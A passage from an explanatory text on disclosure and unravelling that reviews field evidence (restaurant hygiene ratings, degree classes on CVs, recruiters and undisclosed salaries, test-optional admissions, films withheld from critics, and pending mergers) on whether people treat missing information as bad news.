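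Many Yelp users had evidently not known the scores, even though they could have looked them up. This was not a failure to see through non-disclosure, because no restaurant had chosen to keep its score off Yelp, and so a missing score was not evidence that a particular kitchen was dirty. A perfectly skeptical diner who did not look up the scores would have treated all restaurants alike in this respect, and she too would have changed her choices when the scores appeared.

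The 12 percent figure measures the change for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones, which may have gained customers. So, like the fall in sales of the fattiest salad dressings, it does not show that diners had been too optimistic on average.

Dai and Luca then helped design a "hygiene alert", a message that appeared only on the pages of restaurants the city had rated as poor, with high-risk violations. Purchase intentions for these restaurants fell by a further 9 percent. The alert used the same threshold as Dai and Luca's definition of a low score, so it added little information for users who had already read and understood the score. The further fall suggests that some users had overlooked the score or didn't know what counted as a bad one.

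People who overlook a score on the page are unlikely to notice when a score is missing. Disclosure can therefore make little difference when the information takes effort to find. A law that puts scores on a website few diners visit does little to hurt restaurants with poor scores or help those with good ones.

Receiving an alert also affected restaurants' conduct, making them less likely to receive a second. Like the higher scores in Los Angeles, this shows that owners expected diners to react to visible bad news, but it does not show how diners interpret the absence of news.

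### Wales and England

Food businesses in Wales and England receive a hygiene rating from 0 to 5, which the Food Standards Agency publishes online. Businesses in Wales have had to display their rating at the entrance since November 2013, but display is voluntary in England.

A higher display rate in Wales would show mainly that businesses obey the law. Comparing average ratings would have the same limits as comparing scores in Los Angeles, because the result would reflect how businesses and inspectors behave. Ratings are also public in both countries, though more visible in Wales, and businesses in England know that customers can find their rating online.

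The most useful evidence on inference would come from English restaurants that don't display their ratings. Because the ratings are public, a researcher could calculate the true average for these restaurants and ask passers-by to guess the rating of a restaurant with no sticker. Suppose that all restaurants averaged 4.5, those without a sticker averaged 4.0, and people guessed 4.3. People would have marked the restaurant down by 0.2 points when 0.5 was warranted, or 40% of the full discount. The researcher would also have to ask whether people had noticed the missing sticker and knew that display was voluntary. Otherwise, a visitor from Wales, where display is mandatory, would look naive about the owner's motives if they assumed that the restaurant was new and awaiting its first inspection.

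The restaurant version of Montero and Sheth's experiment was close to this design, but players learned from the instructions that the owner knew the rating and could hide it. A person walking past a real restaurant may not realize this. Kim and Martin (2021) observed in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?* that little is known about what people learn even from the ratings they see.

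## How employers, admissions officers, investors and film audiences treat missing information

Recruiters, admissions officers and investors judge missing information as part of their jobs, whereas shoppers and diners usually do so in passing, with little at stake. The professionals may have learned what withheld information tends to mean. If ordinary buyers are too trusting because they lack experience, professionals should be more skeptical.

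### Employers who saw no degree class

Lane and Zhou (2022), in *Failure of unravelling theory?*, tested employers in the United Kingdom, where the four main degree classes are first, upper second (2:1), lower second (2:2) and third. They invented 22 recent graduates and sent 12,301 applications in their names to jobs advertised on the website Monster between May 2019 and September 2021. Each graduate had five versions of the same CV. Four gave a degree class, and the fifth mentioned the degree without its class. Lane and Zhou chose at random which version each employer received. They counted an invitation to an interview or to some other conversation about the job as a positive response.

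| Degree class on the CV | Positive responses |
|---|---|
| 1st | 15.0% |
| 2:1 | 13.1% |
| None given | 12.6% |
| 2:2 | 11.3% |
| 3rd | 10.3% |

Employers cared about degree class, since applicants with a 1st got almost 50 percent more positive responses than applicants with a 3rd. Applicants who left out their class had 27 percent higher odds of a positive response than those with a 3rd, a statistically significant difference. They would have done no better than those with a 3rd if employers had assumed the worst about a missing class. They did not differ significantly from applicants with a 2:1 or a 2:2.

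This is the cleanest field test of whether receivers assume the worst, because the same graduate was randomly shown with or without a degree class. Differences between applicants therefore cannot explain the result. Outside an experiment, graduates who leave out a poor degree class may also write better CVs or have more work experience, which an employer would see but a researcher might not.

The applicants were fictional and had no true degree class, so the experiment cannot show how suspicious employers should have been when an applicant didn't state one. It gives only a rough idea of how suspicious employers were. Lane and Zhou note that 76 percent of UK students earned a 2:1 or better in 2018–19, so an employer who treats an applicant with no stated class as slightly worse than a 2:1 may be somewhat suspicious. Suppose that 28 percent of graduates have a 1st, 48 percent a 2:1, 20 percent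 a 2:2 and 4 percent a 3rd. If employers inferred nothing from the omission, they would respond positively to about 13.2 percent of these applicants, the average for all graduates. The actual rate was 12.6 percent, only a fifth of the way from 13.2 percent to the 10.3 percent for applicants with a 3rd.

That fraction is very uncertain. Lane and Zhou sent 2,421 applications without a class, so the margin of error on the 12.6 percent is at least 1.3 percentage points either way. Employers may have inferred nothing, or gone about two thirds of the way to assuming the worst.

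Some employers probably never noticed that the degree class was missing. Only one asked for it in a first reply, although employers often asked about other details, such as where the applicant lived. Lane and Zhou also skipped jobs that required a minimum class, because employers might have assumed that any applicant met the requirement. This was sensible, but it left out the employers who cared most about degree class and were most likely to notice its absence.

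To learn more, employers may also have invited applicants who left out their degree class. Lane and Zhou doubt this, because an employer who wanted to know the class could have asked by email. They also consider whether employers assumed that these applicants had a 3rd but admired their judgment in leaving it out. That explanation contradicts itself, because leaving out a 3rd is good judgment only if employers don't then assume a 3rd.

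Lane and Zhou found no evidence for another possible explanation, that software rejected CVs mentioning a 3rd before anyone read them. They surveyed employers who had responded positively, got 31 usable replies, and concluded that none of these employers filtered CVs in a way that would favor omitting the degree class over listing a 3rd. One recruiter said they searched for terms such as "1st" when a job required it, but that search would also exclude applicants who listed no class. Six employers used artificial intelligence to score CVs. Lane and Zhou tried nine scoring tools they found online, and each gave the same CV the same score whether it listed a 3rd or no class.

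### Recruiters and undisclosed salaries

Callbacks show employers' decisions but not the beliefs behind them. In *Salary History and Employer Demand*, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2023) measured beliefs more directly by posing as the employer. They hired 256 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates to assess candidates for a software engineering job. Each recruiter assessed eight candidates, for a total of 2,048 applications, without knowing that the candidates and the job were fictitious. The researchers randomly varied whether a candidate disclosed her current salary, and whether that salary was low (near the 25th percentile) or high (near the 75th) for her job at her current employer.

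Recruiters estimated the most the employer should be willing to pay, which measures how much they valued the candidate. They also estimated competing offers and recommended a salary. The table gives the average for silent candidates and the estimated difference when a candidate disclosed.

| Recruiter's judgment | Silent candidates | Low salary disclosed | High salary disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
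| Most the employer should pay | $103,000 | −$800 | +$11,100 |
| Typical competing offer | $94,800 | −$400 | +$12,400 |
| Recommended salary offer | $96,500 | −$400 | +$11,800 |

None of the differences in the middle column is statistically significant, so recruiters treated silent candidates much like those with a salary near the 25th percentile. Recruiters offered candidates who disclosed about $7,300 more in salary than silent ones, averaged over low and high disclosed salaries.

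If everyone below the 25th percentile hid their salary and everyone above it disclosed, silent candidates would average about the 12th percentile. Recruiters who placed them at the 25th would be marking them down from the 50th by two thirds as much as they should. But some people also hide their salaries because they value their privacy or fear that a high salary will make them look too expensive. If silent candidates were paid as well as everyone else, any discount would be a mistake.

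The recruiters may have inferred nothing from a candidate's silence and instead relied on the employer's pay range. Agan and colleagues had told them that the employer paid between $70,000 and $120,000 for this job. The midpoint, $95,000, is almost exactly what recruiters guessed as the typical competing offer for a silent candidate. Agan and colleagues tested whether recruiters had misjudged market pay and concluded that this did not drive the results, but the match is still a reason for caution.

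Recruiters reacted to a candidate's silence about salary in much the same way whether or not the application form asked about it. In a related survey by the same researchers, 28 percent of job seekers always disclosed their salary, 52 percent did so only if asked, and 19 percent never did. Silence is therefore much less common when the form asks, and a recruiter who thought about candidates' reasons would probably have reacted more strongly to an unanswered question.

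Disclosing raised the recommended offer by $10,800 for men and $3,900 for women. *Salary History and Employer Demand* (Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 2025), the published version, also reports that recruiters penalized silent women less. This could be a skilled inference, because women in the survey were about 12 percentage points less likely than men to volunteer their salary. But the experimenters had given men higher salaries to disclose, to mimic the gender pay gap. A recruiter who assumed the same hidden salary for a silent man and a silent woman would therefore appear to penalize the man more. In the 2023 regressions that account for the amount disclosed, the gender differences are small and not statistically significant.

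Withholding their salary did not reduce candidates' chance of a callback. Recruiters recommended 64 percent of candidates who withheld it and 63 percent of those who disclosed it. Among candidates who disclosed salaries above $70,000, each additional $10,000 lowered the chance of a callback by about 4 percentage points, apparently because recruiters expected these candidates to cost more. Callbacks are therefore a poor measure of what recruiters infer about a candidate's quality from a missing salary.

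About 14 percent of recruiters dropped out before finishing, more often when the form had no salary question or none of the eight candidates disclosed a salary. Those who remained may have been more comfortable judging candidates without salary information.

### College applicants who withheld test scores

Some American colleges let applicants decide whether to submit scores from the SAT, a standardized admissions test. According to Lane and Zhou, applicants in a 2013 study by Conlin, Dickert-Conlin and Chapman often withheld their scores. In *Inference by college admission departments* (2017), Conlin and Dickert-Conlin concluded that applicants who withheld poor scores had a better chance of admission than those who revealed them.

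This contradicts the idea that admissions officers assume the worst, but it does not prove that they are naive. Suppose everyone who scores below 1200 withholds their score, and these applicants average 1100. An officer who assumes 1100 for each of them is right on average, even though withholding helps an applicant with a 1000 and hurts one with a 1190. To detect naivety, researchers would have to compare the whole group of applicants who withheld scores with equally qualified applicants who disclosed them.

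Unmeasured quality could bias even that comparison. Applicants who know when to withhold a score may also have had better advice on their essays, which would raise their chances regardless of what officers infer from the missing score. A college may also prefer that applicants withhold low scores. If it publishes the average score of only the students who submitted one, it can admit a promising applicant with a low, withheld score without lowering that average. An admissions officer might then correctly guess that the score is low and still prefer not to receive it.

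### Films that critics could not review in advance

Film studios normally show new films to critics before release. When a studio withholds a film from critics, the public has to decide whether to see it on the opening weekend without reviews. *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) covers all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld 163 of them from critics.

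Critics reviewed the withheld films after release, so Brown and colleagues could compare their quality with that of other films using Metacritic scores, which average critics' ratings. The published averages imply that withheld films ranked around the 21st percentile. A moviegoer who inferred nothing from the lack of reviews would have expected the 50th percentile, about 29 points too high, while one who assumed the worst would have been about 21 points too low.

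Brown and colleagues then compared the revenue of withheld and reviewed films, accounting for critics' and fans' ratings, the number of theaters, production and advertising budgets, the stars' fame, competing films, genre, age rating and release date. The analysis covers the 1,303 films with budget data. The percentages in the table are converted from their logarithmic estimates.

| Extra revenue of withheld films | 2000–2009 | 2000–2005 | 2006–2009 |
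|---|---|---|---|
| Opening weekend | 23% | 6% | 35% |
| Total in the United States | 34% | 13% | 47% |

In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) estimate that films withheld from critics before release earned a box-office premium of 10 to 30 percent over the 2000s as a whole. Their estimates for 2000–2005 alone are not significantly different from zero.

The premium is an average across withheld films. By the same logic as the test based on total sales of unlabeled salad dressings, it suggests that audiences expected too much of these films as a group.

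Fans' ratings support this explanation. On a ten-point scale, fans rated withheld films about half a point lower than reviewed films of comparable quality, which is consistent with disappointment. The premium was also weaker in foreign markets, especially Mexico, where films often opened after American reviews had appeared. An earlier draft of *To Review or Not to Review?*, based on 856 films, found no premium abroad or in DVD sales.

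However, studios chose which films to withhold, and they may have chosen films with appeal that critics' ratings do not capture, such as a bad film with an excellent trailer. Brown and colleagues reasoned that studios would advertise such films heavily, but the premium was smaller for withheld films with large marketing budgets. When they compared withheld films with reviewed ones that had seemed equally likely to be withheld, the estimated premium for the decade rose to between 43 and 70 percent, but the estimate for 2000–2005 was negative and not statistically significant. Neither check rules out appeal that a studio recognized but the researchers could not measure, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that selection may have played a part.

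Two features of the estimates suggest that something besides missing reviews contributed to the revenue premium for films withheld from critics. First, the premium is larger than a completely naive audience would be expected to produce. In the same analysis, a film that critics ranked 29 percentile points higher earned only about 15 percent more on its opening weekend, while withheld films earned 23 percent more. The margin of error includes 15 percent, but even that figure requires every moviegoer to be naive. Second, critics' ratings of withheld films were available by the Monday after release, so a premium caused by missing reviews should have shrunk after the first weekend. Instead, the premium was larger for total revenue than for the opening weekend. Late reviews may reach fewer people, but that would explain a slow decline in the premium better than an increase.

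Brown and colleagues also estimated how many steps of reasoning moviegoers complete. Their model resembles a level-k model, except that each person assumes that others are a mix of all the types who take fewer steps. Someone who takes no steps expects a withheld film to be at the 50th percentile, someone who takes one step expects the 25th, and people who take more steps expect it to be lower still. In the earlier draft, they estimated that moviegoers take one to two steps. In the 2013 article, they describe their estimates as fairly close to those from laboratory experiments, especially for 2000–2005.

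That depth of reasoning implies fairly accurate beliefs. In the model, moviegoers who average one step of reasoning would expect withheld films to rank at about the 32nd percentile on average, and those who average two steps would expect about the 22nd. Even with one step, they would overrate withheld films by only 11 percentile points, worth about 6 percent of opening-weekend revenue in the simple comparison. Limited reasoning can therefore explain part of the 23 percent premium, but much of it would have to come from selection or from moviegoers who never thought about the missing reviews. Brown and colleagues expect that many people do not know whether critics saw a film in advance.

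Studios seem to have learned gradually that withholding films from critics before release was profitable. They did this with about 6 percent of the films analyzed from 2000 to 2005 and 18 percent from 2006 to 2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios had overestimated how skeptical audiences were, and that they learned from box-office results faster than audiences learned from bad films. A studio sees the revenue from every film it releases, but a disappointed moviegoer may blame the actors or the script without connecting her mistake to the missing reviews.

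### Investors waiting for news of a merger

Investors often have to interpret the absence of an event when nobody has chosen to hide anything. Giglio and Shue (2014), in *No News Is News*, studied the year after companies announce a merger. Until the merger is completed or withdrawn, the time it has been pending is informative. An earlier draft (Giglio and Shue, 2012) reports that the chance of ever completing the deal falls rapidly after six months.

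An invented example shows why a delay in completing a merger matters. Of 100 announced mergers, 80 will eventually succeed. After six months, 65 have succeeded, 5 have failed and 30 are pending. Only 15 of the pending mergers will succeed, so their chance of success has fallen from 80 to 50 percent without any news about them. If a share in the company being bought is worth $100 if the deal succeeds and $70 if it fails, its value has fallen from $94 to $85. An investor who thinks that nothing has changed will pay $9 too much.

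Giglio and Shue estimated the hazard rate, which is the chance that a pending merger will be completed in the next week. Shue told the Society for Financial Studies that mergers suit this research because the information revealed by the passage of time is easy to quantify. Giglio and Shue found that the hazard rate strongly predicted later returns beyond what investors earn for bearing risk, which it should not have done if share prices had already reflected that information. They conclude that investors react too little to the passage of time, and that changes in risk or obstacles to trading cannot explain the pattern.

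Trading costs may still help the pricing error persist. According to the Chicago Booth business school's account of the research, prices were further off when shares were harder to trade and transactions cost more. An investor who notices the error can't profit from it if the trading costs exceed the gain.

This error differs from the one in the number game. A receiver has to think about a sender's motives to interpret his silence, whereas an investor can interpret a long wait from the record of past mergers alone, because everyone knows that the deal is still pending. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether investors see through strategic silence, but it shows that financial markets can give too little weight to an absence of news even when no one is withholding it. A long wait can also involve strategic silence, since executives may know that a regulator is about to block the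 deal and say nothing. The hazard rate does not distinguish such silence from an ordinary delay.

Lane and Zhou cite *The dog that did not bark* (Zhou and Zhou, 2020) on deliberate silence by companies. They list it among studies that compare the same firm with and without disclosure and find that some firms do better when they withhold information.

### Do professionals read silence better than ordinary buyers?

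There is no clear sign that people see through non-disclosure. Employers preferred applicants who listed no degree class to those who listed a 3rd. Similarly, Lane and Zhou report that Lewis (2010) found used-car buyers preferred cars whose sellers did not mention rust to cars whose sellers admitted it. Neither group assumed the worst about the missing information, but their guesses could still have been right on average.

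Professional experience helps only if people learn from their mistakes. Some receivers in the number game got feedback, but an employer who interviews an applicant who didn't disclose his degree class may never learn what it was, and she learns nothing more about the applicants she rejects. She can make the same judgment for years without discovering whether it was right, as can restaurant customers who never see the kitchen.

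Each decision may also have lower stakes than the decision-maker's job title suggests. An employer who wrongly invites an applicant loses about an hour on an interview and can still ask about the degree before hiring. A moviegoer loses the price of a ticket and an evening. Investors can lose much more, and any investor who notices an overpriced share can sell it, which pushes the price down for everyone. A skeptical employer doesn't affect other employers in this way, so an applicant with a poor degree needs only one employer who overlooks it.

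A professional's job can even give them a reason to accept non-disclosure. Agan and colleagues offered recruiters a bonus for each successful hire, slightly reduced if the salary was high, so a candidate who didn't disclose her pay could be attractive if she was cheap to hire. An admissions officer may care about the college's published scores as well as the applicant's ability. An observer who saw only their decisions might mistake these reasons for favoring a silent candidate for naivety.

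The study designs also limit the comparison. In the experiments with employers and recruiters, missing information was randomly assigned, which rules out unmeasured differences between candidates. But no real person had chosen to withhold anything, so there is no true average for people who withhold to compare the guesses with. Brown and colleagues could measure the quality of withheld films, but the studios had chosen which ones to withhold, so some of the apparent naivety of film audiences may instead reflect the studios' skill in choosing. A fairer comparison would use real applicants who had left out their degree class, and have both recruiters and people with no hiring experience guess it from the same CVs.
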